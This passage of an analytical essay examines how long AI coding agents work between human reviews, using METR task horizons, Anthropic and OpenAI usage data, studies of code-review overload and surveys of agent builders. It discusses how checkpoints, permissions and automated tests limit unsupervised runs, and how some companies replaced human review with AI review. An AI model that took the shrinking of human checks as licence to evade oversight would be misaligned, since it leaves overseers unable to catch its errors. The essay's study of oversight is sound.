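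It also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer instead misses one in ten, a 40-hour project split into five eight-hour intervals has about an 18% chance of containing at least one failed interval when it is finished. Later intervals may build on the bad one, so repairing the project can take much more work than repeating eight hours.

Some failures can't be repaired. If an agent deletes customer records or sends a confidential file to the wrong address in the second hour, a review in the ninth hour comes too late. More frequent reviews help only a little, because the harm can occur between any two of them. The buyer needs to approve such actions before the agent takes them, or deny it the permissions to take them. A company might let an agent write code all weekend but never let it send an email unsupervised.

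Work doesn't always divide neatly either. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A reviewer who checks a third of the way through may not be able to tell whether the agent is close to a solution or has wasted the day. The checkpoint then costs as much as any other but prevents very little wasted work.

Automatic checking changes the result most. If a set of software tests costs $1 to run and catches every failure, the best interval between tests is about an hour and a half. A 40-hour project then needs no human review before delivery and costs about $455, compared with about $920 with a human reviewer at the best interval for human review. The agent could run unsupervised for as long as the buyer liked, without ever working more than about an hour and a half between tests. Long unsupervised runs therefore don't require a long horizon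 if software can reliably judge each step.

That may be how Monks gets its results. An agent that works for 48 hours at five times human speed does work that would take a person 240 hours, or 15 half-lives if the agent's horizon is 16 hours. The constant-hazard model gives it about one chance in 33,000 of success if no errors are corrected along the way. But the agents at Monks check their own and one another's work, so the firm's account is much less surprising than those odds would make it, though it depends heavily on how good the checks are.

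### Whether the work is usable on delivery

Software can check some kinds of result much better than others. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

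*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of a multi-day run. The researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each paper's authors then graded the results. This is closer to a real purchase than most benchmarks are, because the graders knew the problem well and had wanted an answer themselves.

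The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and open-ended research is harder than most paid work. Still, the software tests in the previous example would have missed this failure, because the experiments could run correctly from start to finish while answering the wrong question. A researcher who checked the work on the second day might have noticed this and changed the direction, saving four days of computing.

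A buyer of such work would have good reason to keep a checkpoint even if agents became perfect programmers. The case is much weaker for tasks like translating a program into another programming language, where the old version shows what the new one should do. We should expect multi-day unsupervised runs to appear first in tasks of this kind.

### When reviewers can't keep up

When review is expensive, some companies review less instead of choosing a better interval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had introduced a "2x" mandate. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. As AI came to write about 90% of them, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier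 level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Towards the end of the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, who had not become any faster.

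The requests written by AI were also more work to review. They changed about 56% more lines than the others and, after the mandate, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. This supports the version of the formula in which review effort grows with the amount of work. Reviewers accepted AI-written changes at the same rate as other changes once the researchers controlled for author, month and size. That is mildly reassuring, but overloaded reviewers may accept work they would once have sent back.

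This is some evidence for Gwern's claim that human reviewers become a bottleneck and organisations then replace them with something else. But the company removed checkpoints because there was too much to review, and the figures don't show that its agents had become more reliable. The pieces of work were also far smaller than a program that an agent has worked on for a week. The median AI-written request changed 66 lines.

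Public software projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and that rate hardly changed after agents arrived. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, so a few very active people probably account for much of it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors whose work shows the strongest signs of automation. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before any of their changes showed traces of AI, so their use of agents explains at most part of the difference.

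When people review AI-written code, they seem to spend more effort on it than on code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written requests receive no review at all. Both can be true if reviewers concentrate on the changes that worry them and let the others through.

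A shortage of reviewers raises *r* in the formula. If people must still do the reviewing, the best interval for an agent with a 16-hour horizon lengthens to at most 23 hours of task length. If software replaces the reviewers, that limit on how long the agent can go without a person no longer applies. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to do this for changes of a few dozen lines.

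## How long coding agents run before a person steps in

At the illustrative prices used above, an agent with a five-hour horizon should do about four hours' worth of human work between reviews, which takes 48 minutes if the agent is five times as fast as a person. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models programmers were using at the end of 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. That winter, about 99.9% of stretches of work in Claude Code were shorter than 48 minutes, and half were shorter than about 45 seconds. Most were probably short because the job was small, so the gap doesn't by itself show that users are too cautious.

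### How long turns last

Both figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. It timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions, where a person opens the session and types the instructions.

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause. It suggests that regular users also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved.

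From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter again. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and says programmers may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If the holiday explanation is right, part of the earlier rise came from hobby projects and is weak evidence of what companies want.

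Turn length also falls when agents get faster. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited and repaired 200,000 lines of code in under three hours, a job that took its predecessor more than 20. The logged run would be more than 85% shorter, even though a customer would have wanted the same work done both times.

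Jellyfish Research has data independent of Anthropic's, from telemetry on its own customers' use of Claude Code. The median duration is one minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. Jellyfish adds a minute to every duration, so one minute is the shortest possible value, and the median is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds. These figures probably describe turns, although one chart labels them as sessions, because another chart gives similar values for the longest turns.

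When Claude Opus 4.7 came out, its 99.9th percentile briefly rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90 by late April, within the previous model's range. Jellyfish suggests that users explore what a new model can do before their habits stabilise.

Some of these long turns contain little work. Jellyfish's figures include idle time, and in a small sample it found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated builds and tests. Every ten minutes, another agent ran a scheduled check that produced no output.

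Jellyfish also calls the longest turns more productive, which is true per turn. The top 0.1% produce about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to code) and 11 times as many merged pull requests as turns below the 90th percentile. But the percentiles imply that these turns last more than 20 times as long on average, so they produce no more per minute. They could still appeal to a company short of programmers' attention, because each prompt yields much more work.

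### How much of the agent's time goes to long turns

The share of turns that are long matters less for demand than the share of the agent's time they take. Anthropic doesn't publish that share, but a simple model gives a rough idea of it. As an illustration, suppose that turn lengths are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Then a median *m* of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes determine the whole distribution. The second figure is 60 times the first, and the 99.9th percentile of a bell curve lies 3.09 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithms, *σ*, is therefore ln 60 / 3.09, or about 1.32. The share of agent time in turns longer than *x* is

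Φ(*σ* − ln(*x*/*m*)/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

On this assumption, the 0.1% of turns that last over 45 minutes take about 4% of the agent's time. Turns over a day take about 0.0006%. Half of all agent time goes to turns shorter than about four minutes and 20 seconds.

A heavier tail would greatly increase the estimate for day-long turns. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th-percentile turn is 3.5 times as long as the 99th-percentile turn. If Anthropic's turns beyond 45 minutes followed the same pattern, becoming ten times rarer with each 3.5-fold increase in length, those over a day would account for about 0.3% of agent time. That is nearly 500 times the earlier estimate, yet it is consistent with both published percentiles.

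Percentiles can also miss a small, separate group of very long runs. Suppose one turn in 10,000 lasts 48 hours, as in the first section's example, and the rest follow the lognormal curve. The median would hardly change and the 99.9th percentile would rise by about two minutes, but the 48-hour turns would make up about 14% of the agent's time. The published figures are consistent with such a group but give no evidence of one.

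Background jobs can make the figures too low or too high. If an agent starts a long test and hands control back to the user, the turn ends while the work continues. If it waits for the test to finish, the turn includes hours in which the agent does nothing. The figures also omit non-interactive use, which is a bigger gap. A company can have a program start agents on a schedule or whenever a customer reports a fault. Day-long runs are more likely there than in a session where a programmer is waiting for an answer.

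### Who stops the agent, and why

Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switch to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate is over 40%. Anthropic found that more experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. At the 9% rate, a four-turn session has about a 31% chance of at least one interruption if interruptions occur at random.

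Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. It also says they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Under either explanation, many of these users are still at the screen, so the rise in automatic approval doesn't mean an equal rise in unsupervised work.

Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stops and interruptions in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before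 acting (11%).

Better products could remove some of these stops. A company can supply credentials in advance, and an agent with the right tools can collect its own test results. But users may still want to choose between approaches and give approvals themselves, however good the agent becomes. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the length of a turn partly reflects Anthropic's preferences.

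Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic could examine only single actions by agents that customers build themselves. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or sending a message, and had Claude judge the context of each. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. The share was 87% for simple goals and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long job.

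Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but rarely missed it where it existed. So the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit, and at least 27% of calls probably had nobody involved at the time. The share of runs may be different, because an agent that makes thousands of calls is counted thousands of times. These calls also don't necessarily belong to long tasks. The groups of actions that scored highest for autonomy included routine checks on computer systems, meeting reminders and cryptocurrency trades. This kind of work can go on for months without a person, but each task is tiny.

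### Which decisions users keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns, and Claude takes around ten actions per prompt on average, sometimes over 100.

An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

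This division of labour makes multi-day runs harder to sell than one might expect from high automatic-approval rates. A buyer who leaves an agent alone for a week has to make the planning decisions beforehand or let the agent make them. Most of these users instead decided what to do next after seeing what the agent had done. Some may have worked this way only because the agent was fast enough to make it convenient.

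Users who know their subject get more work out of each prompt. A prompt from a user the classifier rated as an expert leads to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. But much of this gap reflects other differences in the tasks and users. With task type, task value, month, occupation and model family held constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale adds only 9% more actions per prompt, or about 41% from bottom to top.

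In the same study, 91–92% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise succeeded at least in part, but only 28–33% met a strict standard requiring firm evidence in the record, such as passing tests or finished code. The other sessions didn't necessarily fail, but someone had to judge the results without such evidence. Agents can run unsupervised for much longer when software can check the results, as the previous section showed, but most of these sessions left no clear sign that software could do this.

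### Codex and the hours of parallel agents

OpenAI's main study of its coding agent, Codex, instead totals how long all of a user's interactive turns run in a day (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*). The total includes pauses of up to 30 minutes but excludes longer pauses and batch scripts.

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had turns running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, which is possible in one day only with several agents running at once. Three agents working almost around the clock could reach that total, as could 100 agents working 43 minutes each. Outside OpenAI the totals are much lower, and the median user runs Codex only now and then during the day. The 99th percentile still rose over the study period, by about 25% among users in organisations and 50% among individuals.

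In the week before that date, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users never had two turns running at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% never did, and nearly 29% had five or more running at some point. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that more than 60% of Codex users run several tasks at once at some point during the day, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A daily share can't be higher than a weekly share of the same thing, so OpenAI must have counted users or tasks differently. Johnston and colleagues count two turns only if they belong to separate threads and overlap for at least 30 seconds.

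The strongest sign of growing ambition in the Codex data is that users are requesting longer tasks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of sampled individual users who made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. For requests estimated to take more than an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) notes that an AI model made these estimates and that they are directional, not exact.

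The figures also count anyone who made such a request even once in the month, so the rise could come partly from people using Codex more often. If one request in 680 is this large, someone who sends 200 requests a month has about a 26% chance of making at least one. A task that would take a person eight hours might also take the agent only an hour or two. Johnston and colleagues find that large requests tend to come at the start of a thread, with narrower ones following, as we would expect if people hand over a big job, look at the result and then ask for changes.

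In a March 2026 statement quoted in *OpenAI Codex usage data shows developers delegating complex tasks*, OpenAI also said that developers give Codex long, hard tasks to work on while they sleep. This is good evidence that people start tasks they don't intend to watch, but weaker evidence of how long those tasks run, because a task left overnight may finish within half an hour.

### Newer models

Almost all of this data predates the models of late 2026. The most relevant update is an analysis Anthropic published in September 2026 to explain the prices of Opus 5.5. Diario TI's *Anthropic reduce el costo de Claude Opus 5.5 para sesiones largas* reports that the time Claude Code works on each instruction had grown 3.3-fold since March, and that interruptions had fallen by 68%. It also notes that Anthropic gave no sample size, number of sessions or statistical method.

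The effect of the 3.3-fold increase depends on whether it applies to typical turns or to the average. If every turn became 3.3 times as long, the median would still be only about two and a half minutes. If the average grew 3.3-fold while the median stayed at 45 seconds, most of the added time would be in very long turns. The table applies both readings to the lognormal illustration, so none of its rows is a measurement.

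| Assumption | 99.9th percentile | Agent time in turns over 45 minutes | Agent time in turns over a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, early-2026 figures | 45 minutes | 4% | 0.0006% |
| Same, with a heavier tail beyond 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 5% | 0.3% |
| Every turn 3.3 times as long | 2.5 hours | 19% | 0.03% |
| Average 3.3 times as long, median unchanged | 6.7 hours | 51% | 5% |

So even after a large rise in working time, day-long turns account for somewhere between almost none and a noticeable minority of the agent's time. The same analysis found that model calls per instruction grew by a little over 40%. The average time per call, including any waiting around it, must therefore have more than doubled, and much of the rise in working time did not come from agents taking more steps.

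Anthropic is also encouraging longer runs. In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) advises users to hand over the whole task in one message, describe what "done" looks like, say when the agent should stop and ask, let it work, and then check the result. Help Net Security reproduces a testimonial from an early tester, a developer at the legal software company Clio, who left Opus 5.5 alone overnight on a task spanning six codebases. He says it worked for more than 18 hours and needed little correction. That is about 24 times the 99.9th percentile in January, but it is one person's account from launch publicity.

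Subscription limits cut some runs short. Claude Code subscribers have a usage quota that renews every five hours, and the agent can exhaust it in the middle of a task. Diario TI's *Claude Code incorpora un margen de cierre al agotar la cuota* reports that in September Anthropic added a small allowance so that the agent can reach a sensible stopping point. Some turns may therefore be short even though the user wanted a longer one. But many subscribers can pay extra to continue at once, and those who wait instead may not think an uninterrupted run is worth the price.

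### What the logs miss

A vendor may not see all of a long run. For example, a company might use Claude for one part of a project, another developer's model for the next, and its own software to connect them. Each vendor would then see short, separate pieces of what the company considers one run of several days.

Outside researchers can do little to fill the gap. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI developers hold most of the usage data, and that their published analyses often answer questions the developers chose themselves. Public datasets let outsiders ask different questions, but they lean towards casual use. SyFI, a University of Washington project, has published 357,161 agent steps from Claude and Codex, along with code that measures the time from each user message to the agent's last response. Anyone can use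 these to check turn lengths, though the traces may not represent paying customers.

The vendor's logs also contain little information about review after delivery. Two companies' agents might each work for three hours and submit changes of the same size, but one company has an engineer spend the afternoon reading the change while the other puts it straight into use. The first company still relies on a person to check the work, at the end of the run.

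Spending data can't distinguish these cases either. Claude Code Docs' *Manage costs effectively* gives an average cost of about $13 per developer per active day across large companies, and under $30 for 90% of users. Jellyfish Research finds that the median user's monthly cost at a typical company rose from about $5 to $81 in ten months. People are paying more for AI coding tools, but not necessarily for longer runs. A developer who would pay $500 for an agent that could work unattended all weekend could have the same logs and bills as one who wouldn't leave an agent alone at any price, if neither trusts today's agents to do it.

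## What people hand over in chat, office and API use

Programmers are unusual customers because they can test an agent's work and undo its mistakes more easily than most people can. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a wider range of work. It samples about a million conversations from the chat product Claude.ai and a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Coding still makes up about a third of the chat sample and nearly half of the API sample. Claude classifies the transcripts, and Anthropic's researchers work with the totals.

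### Why automated work can be very short

The Index sorts conversations into five patterns, two of which count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user hands over a task and supplies corrections as needed. The other three count as augmentation: the user and Claude refine a piece of work together, the user asks for an explanation, or the user asks for comments on their own work.

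None of these patterns depends on how long Claude works. Suppose a retailer's software sends Claude 100,000 customer emails, one at a time, to label as "billing", "delivery" or "other". If each label takes two seconds, the Index would count 100,000 fully automated tasks, none of which requires sustained work.

Work classed as automation can also be closely supervised. A user who corrects the same email five times may be in a feedback loop, which counts as automation even though the user reads every draft. A question about how compound interest works counts as augmentation, although it involves no work to delegate. A high share of augmentation therefore doesn't show that people want to check on work they could hand over.

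Anthropic (2026) added a five-point measure of autonomy to the January edition of the Index to separate delegation from decision-making. A request to translate a paragraph into French scores high on automation but low on autonomy, because it leaves Claude little to decide. In that edition, API use was much more automated than chat, but Claude had less autonomy in it on average. Businesses had removed people from many small decisions, which is different from buying an agent that makes large decisions alone.

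### How the shares have changed

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gave the first API figures. In August 2025, 77% of API records showed automation, 12% showed augmentation, and the rest fitted neither category. A typical API customer writes a program that supplies the information, and Claude's answer goes straight to an end user or another program.

| Sample | Claude.ai, automation | Claude.ai, augmentation | API, automation |
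|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | — |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | — | 53% | sharply lower |

The chat figures show no steady move towards delegation. Directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% between the first two samples in the table, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Some of the change may also come from the choice of classifying model. When Appel and colleagues reclassified the August conversations with an older Claude model, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the whole fall in the automation share from August to November, and Anthropic also changed the classifying model between those two samples.

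The fall in API automation is harder to interpret. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that automation decreased sharply in the API sample, but augmentation rose only slightly. Many more records must therefore have fitted neither category. PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic doesn't give that reason where it reports the finding, but it is plausible. By February, Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small calls, which are labelled as separate tasks in the Index. A mid-job call might contain only a file's contents and a test result, and a classifier designed for conversations could easily fail to recognise either delegation or collaboration in it.

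If that is what happened, API automation fell partly because agents were doing more of the work, and the drop is weak evidence of whether businesses wanted more human involvement. Two kinds of work that need few people also at least doubled their share of API use between November and February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing investments.

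### What businesses must supply first

Handing over a large task also takes preparation. Across the tasks in the August 2025 API sample, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output, so doubling the input went with about 30% more output. Appel and colleagues give the example of asking Claude for a sales strategy for an important client. Some of the information it needs is in the customer database, but some is known only to the people who deal with the client.

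A person in a chat can supply missing facts as they come up, but a buyer who wants a week of unsupervised work has to supply them beforehand or give the agent a way to find them. This limits demand for long runs, and a better model alone may not fix it, particularly when employees have never written the information down.

Price seems to have mattered less. In an analysis that Appel and colleagues call preliminary, tasks that cost 10% more appeared only about 3% less often than otherwise similar tasks. Those costs were for single calls, so the result doesn't show how buyers would react to a bill for several days of computing.

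### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

Anthropic reports in the June 2026 edition of the Index that producing a blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chat and in Cowork, its agent for office work, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code.

This is good evidence that many of the 13 rounds aren't needed to produce a blog post. On the five-point autonomy scale, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of that gap arises because users delegate more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest because they ask for different things. Claude Code users also choose Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remains when both groups use Sonnet, a mid-range model. So a product's design may affect how much people delegate even when the model is the same.

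The users differ too. Someone who writes blog posts with a coding tool is probably a programmer, and may have saved detailed instructions about style and sources. Other users may work out what they want to say by revising drafts, which would make the 13 rounds part of the writing. A single prompt can also start a short run, and the user may still check the result.

Experienced users don't consistently delegate more either. PPC Land reports that in the March data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task in a directive conversation. Claude judged 73.1% of their conversations successful, compared with 66.7% for newer users. Anthropic had previously suggested that sophisticated users might automate more, and says these results count against this. However, the experienced users may simply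 be more technical, and those who found Claude disappointing may have left.

In Claude Code, experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Both findings make sense if experience mainly teaches people when their involvement is useful. For example, a programmer can stop approving every file edit but still want to discuss the design, and a chat user can learn that it is worth asking for a second and third draft.

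### Higher-paid work takes more turns

In chat and Cowork, conversations about highly paid tasks have more human turns than those about low-paid tasks, though we might expect fewer if buyers most wanted to remove people from valuable work. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that usually perform each task, then compared the highest-wage third with the lowest-wage third. A typical conversation in the top group used 2.07 times as many tokens and had 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. The additional turns and longer replies could together account for nearly all the extra tokens (1.53 × 1.34 ≈ 2.05), with the turns contributing more.

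Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI assists people in high-value work more than it replaces them. That is reasonable, but the extra turns may just mean that the jobs are larger. Each turn yields about a third more output, so people step in more often per conversation but less often for a given amount of output.

Token use is also only loosely linked to wages. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so we don't know whether pharmacists wrote those conversations. The kind of output accounts for about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens, since higher-paid occupations more often need outputs that take a lot of computing, such as apps.

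Users also leave Claude the fewest decisions in calculations and translations, and many more in apps, games and presentations. Across types of output in chat and Cowork, average autonomy and median token use correlate at 0.68. So people delegate judgment in large pieces of work even in products where they usually stay for the whole conversation.

### Success on longer tasks

Anthropic's January edition also estimated how success changes with task length. Claude judged from each transcript whether it had succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do the task alone. The researchers averaged these answers for each type of task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and fitted a straight line to the averages.

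In the API sample, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on those of more than five hours. The trend line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, the success rate fell much more slowly, and the trend line, when extended, reaches 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic compares these figures with METR's 50% horizons of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The usage data comes from just before the release of Opus 4.5.

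The API figure is similar to METR's, but the pattern behind it is quite different. An agent with a constant risk of failure and a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours would complete about 91% of half-hour tasks, but Claude judged only around 60% of the API tasks under an hour successful. Most failures on these short tasks must therefore have causes other than length, such as missing information or a badly specified request. Some may not be failures at all. Each API record contains one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a response that correctly completes the third of ten steps might look like an unfinished job. For these reasons, the 3.5-hour figure shouldn't go into the earlier formula for the best interval between reviews.

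Both crossing points are also sensitive to small errors in Claude's judgment, because the lines are shallow. The average chat task would have taken a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of chats succeeded. A line from that point to 50% at 19 hours falls by only about one percentage point per hour. If Claude overestimated its chats' success rate by five percentage points, the crossing would move from 19 hours to about 14.

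### Correction and selection

Anthropic's main explanation for the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours is that people in a chat correct mistakes as they go. Suppose a job has four steps and Claude gets each one right 80% of the time. Without correction, it completes the whole job 41% of the time. Now suppose the user notices every failed step and asks Claude to try once more, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job 85% of the time, with no improvement in the model.

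The 19-hour figure therefore applies to tasks that a person and Claude do together, not to tasks that a buyer could hand over without supervision. If anything, it suggests that buyers have good reason to stay involved in long tasks, at least with the models of late 2025.

But people bring different tasks to the two products, so the gap between the two crossing points doesn't measure the value of that involvement. The API sample contained more coding and office administration, while chat contained more teaching and creative work. People also choose tasks they expect to go well. A company may send Claude its standard invoices after a successful trial and keep the unusual ones for its staff. METR instead gives every model a fixed set of tasks, including those a customer would have known to avoid.

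If people avoid likely failures, observed success rates overstate how well Claude would do on all the work they have. This selection can also make the line flatter. Someone might try Claude on a ten-minute task without much thought, but would probably want a reason to expect success before preparing the material for a 20-hour one. When a better model arrives, users may bring it harder tasks, leaving its success rate unchanged. Anthropic warns that better models therefore might not improve the results in this chart.

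Large tasks don't necessarily need long runs either. Claude estimated that the average chat task in February 2026 would have taken a person about 184 minutes alone and took about 14 minutes with Claude. If that ratio held for a 40-hour job, a user working with Claude would finish it in a little over three hours. A user who can finish the job in an afternoon, correcting mistakes along the way, has much less reason to want an agent that works alone for days.

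## What companies say in surveys and interviews

Usage logs record when a person stops an agent, but the people who build and buy agents can explain why. The most detailed study of the builders, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems. Its main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilots.

### Most agents stop within ten steps

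In 68% of these systems, the agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it runs fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question. They weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would give the 68% figure a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

A low step count can mean that the job was short rather than that a person interrupted a longer one. A human-resources agent asked about parental leave might find the employee's contract, read the company's policy, check the local rules and answer, finishing the job in four steps. Other agents stop because they need permission, such as one that proposes a repair to a failing computer system and leaves an engineer to carry it out. The survey figure doesn't separate these two cases. It is also close to the figure for ordinary use of Claude Code, where Claude takes around ten actions per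 prompt on average, though the respondents may have counted steps differently.

In 16 of the 20 systems covered by the interviews, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance, and the agent decides only how to do each one. One insurance agent looks up what a patient's policy covers, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks, always in that order. It doesn't need much persistence because its developers have already chosen the steps.

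### Why builders limit autonomy

Teams told Pan and colleagues that they limit how many steps their agents take because the problems are complex, the agents' plans vary unpredictably, and long chains of steps take too long. Reliability is the main difficulty overall. Technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

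Many of the applications tolerate slow answers, and Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore let models compute for longer. An employee who would need an afternoon to write a report can easily wait several minutes for an agent to write it. But that employee won't necessarily accept the report unchecked, and may still read every line.

Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. Some agents can read a company's systems but not change them, and others have only the permissions of the employee who uses them. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, so errors do less harm and an expert is nearby.

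Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely. That agent writes code in an isolated environment, and automated tests check its changes before they go live. This fits the earlier calculation that dependable checks that take little effort allow much longer runs. The insurance agent's developers have no such test because mistakes show up only later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

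People therefore do much of the checking. Among the 31 respondents who said how they evaluate their agents, 74% use human judgment, 52% use another AI model and 42% use fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so this question doesn't support the study's claim that 74% depend "primarily" on people. Three-quarters of those who use a model as judge also use people. In some systems, the model sends low-confidence cases to an expert, who also reads a random sample of the rest. If the model flags 10 cases in 100 and the expert samples 5% of the other 90, the expert reads about 15 cases instead of 100, and the system as a whole is still supervised.

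Few teams are well placed to decide how much longer their agents could run between checkpoints, which is hard to judge without knowing how often the agents fail on jobs of different lengths. Fifteen of the 20 teams have no standard set of test tasks and rely instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. They may be right, but better models and tests could remove most of the reasons the teams gave. The researchers also found that research prototypes run many more steps than deployed systems, and infer that teams experiment with autonomy and then cut it back before release. But the two groups contain different systems, so some prototypes may keep their longer runs after release.

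The data comes from April to November 2025, before nearly all the models now in use were released. It also comes from people who build agent systems, so it largely leaves out programmers who buy a finished coding agent and leave it running overnight, companies that considered agents and rejected them, and customers who wanted more autonomy than their supplier offered.

### Review as an obstacle

A year later, the amount of output people had to check was still a major complaint. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the economists Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and classified close to 300 uses of AI. The companies included new AI firms, law practices, dental groups and a trucking company.

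The business site Inc. Russia reports how often interviewees mentioned each obstacle:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Volume of AI output to review | 49 |
| Resistance from employees | 43 |
| Need for expert checks and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical clients | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

One interviewee could account for several mentions, so these numbers aren't the share of companies that faced each problem. The two obstacles about checking probably overlap as well. Still, the gap between 49 and 4 is large enough to suggest that checking was a more common problem than regulation in the uses these companies tried. The count would miss projects that a company's lawyers ruled out at the start, and some expert checks may exist because a law or contract requires them.

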